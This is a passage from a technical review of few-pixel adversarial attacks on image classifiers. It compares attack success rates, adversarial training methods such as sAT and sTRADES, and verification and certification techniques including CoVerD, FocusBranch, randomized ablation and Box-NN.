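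Still, the ratios resemble those that Carlini and Wagner found ten years earlier. In their results, a random target needed 2.2 times as many pixels as the easiest target on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 times as many on ImageNet. Better attacks have reduced the pixel counts, but they don't seem to have reduced the relative difficulty of a targeted attack. We would expect this if the ratio depends mainly on the number of wrong labels.

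Zhou and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, a type of network largely missing from the one-pixel studies. By changing at most 0.1% of the colour values, σ-zero fooled both the transformer and the ResNet-50 on all 200 images. When the attack had to produce a chosen label, it succeeded on 57.5% of images for the transformer and 60.5% for the ResNet. When any wrong label counted as success, PGD₀ and RLGPA fooled the transformer less often than the ResNet, so testing with only those attacks could have made the transformer seem much more robust.

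### A few large changes or many small ones

A limit on how many pixels can change still lets an attacker change each of those pixels completely. Attackers can also make smaller changes to more pixels. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested how well this works when the total change, measured by the L1 norm, is limited. They also capped how far any one colour value could move, then lowered the cap and measured how often each attack still succeeded.

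On CIFAR-10 the total change was limited to 4. Without a cap on the change to each colour value, an attacker could reach this limit by moving just four values from 0 to 1. With a cap of 32 brightness levels out of 255, an attacker must change at least 32 values to reach the limit, and with a cap of 16 levels, at least 64.

Shirian and colleagues ran three L1 attacks on two ordinary networks for each of three image collections. In all 18 cases, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under at least one cap of 32 levels or lower. At the lowest such cap in each case, the median was 97%. For example, one attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 16 levels. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, where the total was limited to 20, the same attack's success rate fell from 89.0% to 85.0% with a cap of four levels.

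To measure how widely an attack spreads its changes, Shirian and colleagues use the effective support:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_1^2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}$$

The effective support $S$ equals $s$ if an attack changes $s$ values by the same amount. If a few values change much more than the rest, $S$ is close to the number of large changes. The median $S$ nearly tripled under the selected caps.

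If the boundary is flat, spreading a fixed L1 total over more coordinates should reduce an attack's success, because changing the coordinate with the largest weight has the most effect per level. The small drops in success therefore suggest that many coordinates have similar effects, or that a colour value has less effect per level as it moves further. An attacker limited to a few pixels must make large changes to them, but smaller changes spread over more pixels can also fool the network.

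The attack has to apply the cap throughout its search. Clipping the changes only after an uncapped search gave success rates up to 88 percentage points lower. The effect of a cap varied more from case to case for adversarially trained networks.

Zhong and Liu ran a related test with pixel counts. They attacked an ordinary network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack changed only the pixels inside a shape and limited how far each colour value could move. The table gives the robust accuracy, which was 83.0% before the attack.

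| Largest change to a colour value | Circle of 208 pixels | Letter "A" of 1,747 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 44.2% | 2.0% |
| 16 levels | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| 32 levels | 15.6% | 0.8% |
| 64 levels | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The circle at 64 levels and the letter at 8 levels allow nearly the same total change, with L1 norms of about 157 and 164. The letter was more effective (2.0%, versus 8.8% for the circle), although the shapes differ in more than size.

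Attacks can also fall between these extremes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared $L_p$ norms from $L_1$ to $L_2$, adjusting each norm's budget so that the attack cut the network's accuracy to a third. Values of $p$ from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrated and smooth changes.

### Training against faint changes

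Adversarial training usually targets faint changes to the whole image, but it also gives some protection against few-pixel changes. The next table shows the results of GRS and its simpler version on CIFAR-10, with one network for each kind of training. The last column is for a network trained on few-pixel changes.

| Pixels changed | Ordinary | Trained against L-infinity changes | Trained against L2 changes | Trained against few-pixel changes (sAT) |
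|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 22.5% | 32.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | not tested | 9.5% | 14.3% | 45.9% |
| 20 | not tested | 4.6% | 6.4% | 34.8% |
| 30 | not tested | 0.4% | 0.5% | 19.7% |

Across nine networks trained against faint changes, robust accuracy ranged from 3.1% to 11.8% when an attack could change 20 pixels. Accuracy still collapses with this training, but the attack must change several more pixels than it would without it.

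Adversarial training's benefit against few-pixel attacks is notable because the changes used in training were much smaller, in both L2 and L-infinity norm, than a change to one pixel can be. L2 training on CIFAR-10 typically allows changes of length 0.5, while turning one colour pixel from black to white has length 1.7. L-infinity training typically allows each colour value to move by eight levels out of 255.

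Training against L1 changes protects better against few-pixel attacks than training against L-infinity or L2 changes. In Zhong and Liu's tests with sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels, two L1-trained networks kept about 17% accuracy, compared with 5% to 7% for L-infinity training and 5% to 14% for L2 training. The L1 budget of 12 is large enough to turn four colour pixels from black to white, so the L1-trained networks had trained on changes closer to those in the test.

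Another possible reason comes from linear classifiers, where training that increases the L-infinity distance to the boundary favours a small total absolute weight, which can mean a few large weights and many near zero. Increasing the L1 distance instead favours even weights, which also raise the minimum number of pixels that must change to cross the boundary.

Croce and Hein's results on MNIST fit this account. When CornerSearch could change up to 15 pixels, robust accuracy was 9.2% for an ordinary network, 0.0% after L-infinity training and 55.4% after L2 training. The account fits CIFAR-10 less well, because L-infinity training raised robust accuracy at ten pixels from 2.2% to 10.8%. Some other effect of the training must have outweighed any concentration of the weights on that dataset.

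L-infinity training did little for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. At 20 pixels, two L-infinity-trained networks kept 20.3% and 16.9% under GRS, compared with 17.2% for an ordinarily trained one. XCiT-S12, a transformer with L-infinity training, kept 44.6%. Without results for an ordinarily trained XCiT, it is unclear how much of this comes from the training and how much from the design.

### Training on few-pixel changes

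The most direct defence is to train on few-pixel adversarial examples. Zhong and Liu's method, sparse adversarial training or sAT, works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and run Sparse-PGD on them for up to 20 steps.
2. Adjust the network's weights so that it gives the altered images their correct labels.
3. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

The attack may change 120 pixels during training, although the tests allow only 20. Sparse-RS would be unsuitable for step 1 because it finds few adversarial examples in so few steps.

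A variant called sTRADES trains the network to give an unaltered image its correct label and to give the altered version the same probabilities as the unaltered one. If the network gives a photograph 80% for "cat" and 15% for "dog", those probabilities, called soft labels, become the target for the altered photograph in place of 100% for "cat".

The next table compares clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) with robust accuracy at 20 pixels on CIFAR-10. All the robust accuracies come from sparse-AutoAttack.

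| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% |
| Against L1 changes (two networks) | 76.2% and 80.7% | 16.8% and 16.9% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with more soft labels and noise | 82.2% | 65.5% |

GRS lowers the sAT and sTRADES figures to 34.8% and 58.0% on its own sample of test images.

On CIFAR-10, sTRADES lowers clean accuracy by about four points and sAT by about nine. The last row comes from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025), whose additions raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points over plain sTRADES but lowered clean accuracy by 7.6 points. In Zhong and Liu's test on 500 ImageNet-100 images, however, the sAT network had higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one (86.2% versus 83.0%).

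For training to make a network robust to few-pixel changes, the attack used in training has to be strong. In 2019, Croce and Hein trained a network with PGD₀, and its accuracy was 46.0% under CornerSearch at ten pixels. Zhong and Liu also trained two networks with PGD₀, but these networks had accuracies of only 2.4% and 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels.

Cutting Sparse-PGD from 20 steps to one during training makes sAT fail completely. In one test by Zhong and colleagues, the resulting network correctly labelled 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack, compared with 77.5% of unaltered images, but its robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 0.0%. The network had learned to recognise the changes made by the one-step attack and had no protection against others.

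Zhong and colleagues then tested whether the one-step attack had changed the pixels by the wrong amount, by scaling down its changes by various factors. This is enough to reveal the weakness of networks that fail in this way under L-infinity training, but here the accuracy never fell below 69%. The stronger attacks also changed very different pixels, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack had been changing the wrong pixels.

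They also found that few-pixel training is unusually unstable. A small update to the weights can make a different set of pixels the most harmful, which abruptly changes the direction in which training should adjust the weights. Their upper limit on the size of this shift grows with the distance between the old and new worst changes. For few-pixel changes, that distance can be large because the two may have no pixels in common. Soft labels and a partial weight on unaltered images make training smoother. With these additions and random noise, one-step training reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes, while the 20-step version took more than five hours to reach 65.5%.

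### Why gradients mislead on these networks

Attacks that rely on the gradient do badly on networks trained with sAT and sTRADES. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, both versions of Sparse-PGD left accuracy at about 75% on the sAT network and 80% to 84% on the sTRADES network. Sparse-RS, which does not use the gradient, reduced accuracy to 35.2% and 61.4%, respectively.

The training itself probably causes much of this. It uses Sparse-PGD to find adversarial examples, so it rewards any change in the weights that makes Sparse-PGD fail. Such a change can make the network harder to fool, but it can also make the gradients point towards harmless pixels. The earlier measurements showed that the gradient's predictions on these networks do tend to rank pixels in the wrong order. Zhong and Liu point to another cause, which also affects networks trained against L-infinity changes.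 After each gradient step, the attack has to return to the k-pixel neighbourhood, which often moves it well away from the direction of the gradient.

An acceptance rule protects a search from such gradients, because a bad proposal only wastes a step. When GRS accepted every proposal on the sTRADES network, robust accuracy rose from 58.0% to 87.2%. With the rule in place, GRS did 3.4 points better than Sparse-RS, even though the search accepted its proposals less often than random ones. The paper does not explain this result.

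### Compact groups of pixels

Other results from Zhong and Liu show that even the strongest of these searches miss many adversarial examples. They tested attacks that may change only small square patches, with the attacker choosing the patches' positions and colours. Two patches of 3 by 3 pixels cover at most 18 pixels, so every successful attack with them is also a successful 20-pixel attack. Likewise, every successful attack with two patches of 10 by 10 pixels is also a successful 200-pixel attack.

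| Network | Any pixels | Two patches |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% (20 pixels) | 1.7% (at most 18) |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 61.7% (20 pixels) | 46.7% (at most 18) |
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 0.0% (200 pixels) | 4.0% (at most 200) |
| ImageNet-100, sAT | 61.2% (200 pixels) | 10.0% (at most 200) |

Attacks that could choose any pixels did better than patch attacks on the ordinary networks, as expected with more options, but worse on the networks trained on few-pixel changes. They must therefore have missed adversarial examples on the trained networks. The true robust accuracy of the sTRADES network at 20 pixels is thus at most 46.7%. The 58.0% from GRS appears to be for the same network, so it is probably at least ten points too high. On ImageNet-100, the patches remove most of the apparent robustness to 200-pixel changes.

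Training on adversarial patches helps networks resist them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on 3 by 3 patches kept 72.3% accuracy against two such patches, and an ImageNet-100 network trained on 10 by 10 patches kept 35.8%.

The free searches may miss patches because they start from scattered pixels and swap some of them at a time. If a patch works only once most of its pixels have changed, the first few swaps towards it bring no improvement, so a search that accepts only improvements rejects them. Pixel effects on these networks were nearly additive, but they were measured by swapping one pixel for another, so they do not rule out groups of neighbouring pixels that work only together.

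## Proving that no few-pixel change reaches a wrong region

Certificates rule out even the changes that no attack has tried. Researchers obtain them either by analysing an existing network or by building a classifier designed to make the proof easy. The analysis can give exact answers, but so far only for small networks. Some purpose-built classifiers work on ImageNet but make more mistakes on unaltered images.

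### A linear function below the margin

The sorted-effects rule gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the k-pixel neighbourhood. A network's margin is not linear, but a verifier can construct a linear function $L$ that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the neighbourhood. Every image $x'$ in the neighbourhood then satisfies

$$m(x') \geq L(x') \geq L(x) - \left(e_{(1)} + \dots + e_{(k)}\right)$$

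where $e_{(1)}, \dots, e_{(k)}$ are the $k$ largest pixel effects on $L$. If the right-hand side is positive, no change to $k$ pixels can alter the prediction. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because $L$ may lie far below the margin.

To construct $L$, the verifier replaces every ReLU unit with a straight line. Suppose a unit's input $z$ always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Its output, $\max(0,z)$, never rises above the line from $(-0.5, 0)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. The verifier uses this upper line if a higher output would lower the margin, and otherwise uses a line that stays at or below the output. It works through the layers in order because the lines for each unit depend on the range of its input.

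Take an image of three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, all mid-grey with the value 0.5, and a network with the margin

$$m = 0.8 - \max(0, a-0.5) - \max(0, b-0.5) - \max(0, c-0.5)$$

Changing one pixel lowers the margin to 0.3 at worst, so the image is safe from any one-pixel change. The verifier bounds the three units from above by the lines $0.5a$, $0.5b$ and $0.5c$, which gives the lower bound $L = 0.8 - 0.5(a+b+c)$ on the margin. At the original image, the margin is 0.8 but $L$ is 0.05. Changing one pixel can lower $L$ by 0.25, to −0.2, so this bound doesn't prove that the image is safe.

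Checking the pixels separately solves this. If only $a$ can change, the units for $b$ and $c$ always output 0 and need no approximation. $L$ becomes $0.8 - 0.5a$, and its minimum of 0.3 is exact. Three such checks, one for each pixel, prove that the image is safe.

With more than two labels, ruling out an untargeted attack requires a positive lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label. For a targeted attack, a positive lower bound on the correct label's lead over the target is enough, because the target cannot have the highest logit if the correct label's logit is higher.

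On real networks, the bound is often too loose to prove an image safe even against a one-pixel change. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, five of which appear below. The count of images that are actually safe comes from an exact verifier.

| Network | Correctly classified | Safe from every one-pixel change | Proved safe by the bound alone |
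|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional | 86 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 70 | 61 | 0 |

The exact counts also show how many photographs are vulnerable to a one-pixel change, which the one-pixel searches left open. Of the 70 photographs that this CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly, exactly nine, or 13%, have a one-pixel change that makes the network misclassify them. The network is small and its training included faint adversarial changes, so the figure doesn't carry over to the ordinary networks in those searches.

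The bound depends on the exact shape of the neighbourhood. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the smallest convex shape containing it is the part of the box where the pixels' movements, each as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range, add up to at most $k$. Dropping the requirement to stay inside the box hardly increases the volume for large images, but it lets one pixel move $k$ times as far as its range allows. The bound then has to subtract $k$ times the largest single-pixel effect. For one unit in their three-input example, this lowers the bound from −10.6 to −19.15.

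### Covering many supports at once

Checking every support separately gives tight bounds, but a digit image has 2.4 trillion five-pixel supports. Verifiers reduce the number of checks by letting more than $k$ pixels vary at once. If the label stays the same for all values of a set of 30 pixels, it also stays the same for all 142,506 five-pixel supports inside that set.

A covering design is a collection of larger sets chosen so that every k-pixel support lies inside at least one of them. Suppose an image has seven pixels and an attacker may change two. There are 21 possible pairs, but these seven sets cover them all:

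{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}

If the verifier proves that the label holds however pixels 1, 2 and 3 change, it has also proved this for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Seven successful checks of triples can therefore replace 21 checks of pairs.

CALZONE, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, turns this idea into an exact method:

1. Choose a covering design for the whole image, with sets of up to 99 pixels.
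2. For each set, let all its pixels take any valid value and bound the margin.
3. If the bound is not positive, replace the set with a covering of smaller sets and try those.
4. If the bound still fails for a set of exactly $k$ pixels, settle it with mixed-integer programming.

Mixed-integer programming represents the network exactly. Each ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Once those variables are fixed, the network is linear. The solver searches through the on-off patterns, discarding whole groups that cannot contain an adversarial example, until it finds an example or proves that none exists. Each additional unit of this kind can double the number of patterns, so verifiers try other methods first.

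CALZONE often exceeded its five-hour limit at five pixels because its coverings had too many sets. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which gets smaller coverings from finite geometry. The seven sets above are a small design of this kind, called the Fano plane. These designs are very efficient but exist only for certain numbers of points, which don't include common image sizes.

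CoVerD avoids this problem by using a design with more points than the image has pixels, assigning the pixels to points at random and deleting the unused points. For example, if the pixels of a four-pixel image are assigned to points 1 to 4 of the Fano plane, the sets shrink to {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4}, {3,4} and three single pixels. The verifier can skip the single pixels because they contain no pair, and checking the other four sets covers all six pairs.

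Using larger sets requires fewer checks, but more of those checks fail. For one digit and a budget of four pixels, CoVerD compared a covering of 137,561 sets, averaging 41 pixels each, with one of 292,561 sets averaging 34. In trial runs, the bound succeeded for 66% of 41-pixel sets and 94% of 34-pixel sets, so CoVerD chose the covering with more sets. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It covered about 16 billion supports with 659,326 bound calculations, including those for the smaller sets that replaced failed ones, and did not use mixed-integer programming.

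On images that turned out to be safe, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as CALZONE for four-pixel changes and 5.1 times as fast for five-pixel changes. Within 42 minutes, it also proved some digits safe from any six-pixel change.

Both programs check more than they need to, because they let every pixel in a set change at once when the attacker can change only $k$ of them. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen corrected this by subtracting only the $k$ largest effects within each set. In the three-pixel example, letting both $a$ and $b$ change gives a bound of −0.2, but letting only one change gives 0.05, which is enough for a proof. The correction made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests with safe images.

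### Ruling out supports from a few of their pixels

FocusBranch, the verifier by Deng and colleagues, can also rule out supports after fixing only some of their pixels. Suppose an attacker may change two of four pixels, the linear bound starts at 0.8, and the pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. The two largest effects add up to 0.9, so the basic bound fails. But any pair that includes pixel 3 or pixel 4 lowers the bound by at most 0.6, which is less than 0.8, so those pairs are ruled out. Only the pair {1,2} remains, and the verifier can check it again with tighter lines.

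On a real digit, if the verifier proves that no five-pixel change that includes pixel 17 alters the label, it eliminates 15.5 billion supports with one calculation. If the bound fails to prove this, FocusBranch specifies a second pixel and tries again, skipping any pair that contains a pixel it has already verified alone.

FocusBranch combines this with covering designs, using a focus set $S$ and a level $l$. Each subproblem includes the changes in which at least $l$ of the $k$ altered pixels come from $S$. To bound the margin, FocusBranch subtracts the $l$ largest effects inside $S$ and then the $k-l$ largest among all remaining pixels. If the bound fails, it either covers $S$ with smaller sets or, once $S$ has only $l$ pixels, adds another pixel and raises the level by one. Before starting, it samples subproblems of various sizes and levels to estimate which starting level will be fastest.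 Mixed-integer programming is again the last resort, and 92.6% of the successful proofs did not use it.

### How many images FocusBranch could settle

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 11 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, with 100 images for each and a budget of five changed pixels. Candidate images were correctly classified and had no known adversarial example within that budget. The researchers first ran the σ-zero attack to find such examples, and they also excluded images for which any of the verifiers had found one.

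FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidates on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The strongest earlier method, CoVerD with the correction by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, verified 42.5% and 61.4%.

These percentages exclude images on which attacks had already succeeded. The 11 networks classified 1,058 cases correctly, where a case is one image on one network. These cases divide as follows.

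| Pixels changed | Adversarial example known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

For three-pixel changes, every case has either a successful attack or a proof that none exists, so the robust accuracy of these networks on these images is known exactly. More than a quarter of the cases have neither for six-pixel changes.

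The networks are very small, with 384 to 4,504 neurons. Five of the six fully connected ones were also trained in a way meant to make few-pixel certificates easier, so their results don't describe ordinary networks. Deng and colleagues tested two harder networks, but only for three-pixel changes and on ten images each. On one with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates within an hour each. The other, a CIFAR-10 network, classified nine of the ten photographs correctly. Of those nine, four had known adversarial examples, FocusBranch proved four safe, and one remained undecided.

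Part of FocusBranch's lead comes from running many calculations at once on each processor. When Deng and colleagues turned off this and all other parallel processing, FocusBranch still verified more cases than the earlier method on fully connected networks (292 against 197), but slightly fewer on convolutional ones (140 against 155).

A certificate also depends on the software being correct. Deng and colleagues found that another verification library, auto_LiRPA, reported some images as safe even though other programs had found adversarial examples for them within the same perturbation limit. The mathematics was sound, but the code treated every input as lying between 0 and 1, while some of the networks took rescaled inputs.

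### Voting on copies with most pixels missing

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) describes a classifier that can be certified without analysing the inside of the network. The classifier makes many copies of an image, each keeping only a few randomly chosen pixels, and a network labels every copy. The most common label is the prediction. An attacker who alters a few pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one altered pixel.

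Let the image have $N$ pixels, of which each copy keeps $r$, and suppose the attacker alters $k$. There are $\binom{N}{r}$ possible sets of kept pixels, and $\binom{N-k}{r}$ of them avoid every altered pixel. The chance that a copy keeps at least one altered pixel is therefore

$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{r}}{\binom{N}{r}}$$

A copy that includes none of the altered pixels is the same whether it comes from the original or the altered image, so the network gives it the same label. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most $\Delta$. If the top label has a share above $0.5 + \Delta$, it keeps a majority after any change to $k$ pixels.

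For a digit with 784 pixels, 45 kept and 5 altered, the chance of avoiding all five is

$$\frac{739}{784} \times \frac{738}{783} \times \frac{737}{782} \times \frac{736}{781} \times \frac{735}{780} \approx 0.74$$

so $\Delta$ is about 0.26, and a top label with more than about 0.76 of the vote is safe. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of altered pixels.

| Altered pixels | Chance that a copy keeps at least one | Vote share needed |
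|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 55.7% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 75.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 87.8% |
| 11 | 48.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 51.1% | over 100% |

With 45 pixels kept, this rule can never certify more than 11 altered pixels, even if every copy gets the same label.

The leading label can need fewer votes to rule out one particular wrong label. In the worst case, the leader loses $\Delta$ and the target gains $\Delta$, so the target cannot win if it trails by more than $2\Delta$, or 0.51 in the five-pixel case. If three labels have shares of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, the certificate against untargeted attacks fails, but no five-pixel change can make the third label win.

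There are too many possible copies to label them all, so Levine and Feizi sample 10,000 and calculate a statistical lower bound on the top label's share. Each certificate therefore holds with at least 95% confidence. The network also has to distinguish a missing pixel from a black one, so they represent a grey value $v$ by the pair $(v, 1-v)$ and a missing pixel by $(0,0)$, which matches no shade of grey.

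Keeping fewer pixels in each copy reduces the attacker's influence but makes the copy harder to recognize. The last column below gives the largest number of altered pixels for which at least half of all test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 |
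| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5% | 11 |

Comparable ordinary networks reach about 99% accuracy on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 76% on ImageNet. At the settings with the best certificates, the guarantee therefore lowers accuracy by about 2 points on MNIST and 15 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Classifying a single image also takes thousands of network runs.

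### Tighter votes and Box-NN

Later methods certify robustness to changes in more pixels. Pal and colleagues describe two of these methods and compare the methods' median certificates on MNIST with those of their own classifier, Box-NN.

| Method | Median certified pixels on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi | 8 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, majority vote | 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | 10 |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd, improved vote counting | 12 |
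| Box-NN | 13 |

Jia and colleagues (2022) kept the random copies but calculated more precisely how far an attacker can shift the votes. They used the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result about the best way to tell two distributions apart.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replaced the random copies with fixed, separate groups of pixels, each of which casts one vote. Each pixel belongs to only one group, so $k$ altered pixels change at most $k$ votes. Each changed vote can narrow the leader's advantage by two, since the leader may lose a vote that the runner-up gains. If 28 groups vote 24 to 4, the advantage is 20, so no nine-pixel change can overturn the result. This certificate involves no sampling, so it holds with certainty.

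Box-NN gives an image the label of the stored box that the fewest of its pixels fall outside, rather than taking votes. Suppose a digit has 20 pixels outside the nearest "3" box and 47 outside the nearest box with any other label. Changing 13 pixels could at most raise the first count to 33 and lower the second to 34, so the label would still be "3". On Fashion-MNIST, Box-NN's median certificate is 22 pixels, compared with 16 for Levine and Feizi's method.

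Pal and colleagues train Box-NN by placing boxes around randomly selected training images and then adjusting the sides by gradient descent. Each box initially extends 0.1 either side of each pixel's value. The number of pixels outside a box provides no useful gradient, so training uses each pixel's distance outside the box instead.

Although Box-NN gives larger certificates, voting methods with suitable settings classify more images correctly when the attacker can change only a few pixels or none. Pal and colleagues report results only for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and say that boxes aligned with the pixel axes are harder to learn for more complicated images.

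### Between the proofs and the attacks

Attacking the voting classifier took far more altered pixels than the proofs cover. Levine and Feizi's attack on 275 MNIST digits needed a median of 31 altered pixels, even though they counted a refusal to choose a label as a success. The same attack needed a median of nine on an ordinary convolutional network. The median certificate for the voting classifier is eight pixels, so the smallest change that succeeds has a median between nine and 31 pixels. More decisive votes could not close this gap, since the rule certifies at most 11 pixels at this setting.

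On ImageNet, with 1,000 pixels kept, the rule can certify at most 34 altered pixels. Among the 61% of images certified for the correct label, the median certificate was 33 pixels, so many of these images might withstand much larger changes than the rule can certify.

The guarantees are still strong compared with ordinary networks' accuracy under attack. About 30% of the 400 ImageNet images that Levine and Feizi tested have a certificate for at least 33 pixels. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified at most 17.2% of images correctly when the GRS attack could change 20 pixels. On CIFAR-10, the voting classifier keeps at least 50% accuracy under any seven-pixel change, while GRS reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.0% by changing five pixels. The network trained with sAT kept 71.2% accuracy under the same five-pixel attack but has no such guarantee.

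### Ordinary ImageNet networks

These programs are far from being able to verify an ordinary ImageNet network exactly. The first layer of a ResNet-50 alone has about 800,000 units, more than 170 times as many as the largest network on which Deng and colleagues tried five-pixel changes. Each layer of approximations also tends to loosen the bounds, and verifying the large MNIST network often required mixed-integer programming even for three-pixel changes.

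The number of supports is just as serious a problem. A 224 by 224 crop has about 21 trillion three-pixel supports, nine times the number of five-pixel supports in an MNIST digit. Covering every five-pixel support in the crop would take at least a trillion sets of 200 pixels, the largest size that CoVerD considers. At the 16 milliseconds per set that CoVerD took on a small MNIST network, checking them would take one graphics processor more than 500 years.

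FocusBranch could in principle avoid most of this work by specifying only one or two pixels at a time, but on convolutional networks it almost always started with complete supports. An early unit in these networks depends on only a few pixels, so even one unspecified change can account for much of the variation in its input, and the bounds stay loose.

Testing every colour at every pixel, one pixel at a time, would also give a proof for one-pixel changes to 8-bit images. But an ImageNet crop has about 840 billion one-pixel variants, which would take more than two and a half years to test at 10,000 images per second.
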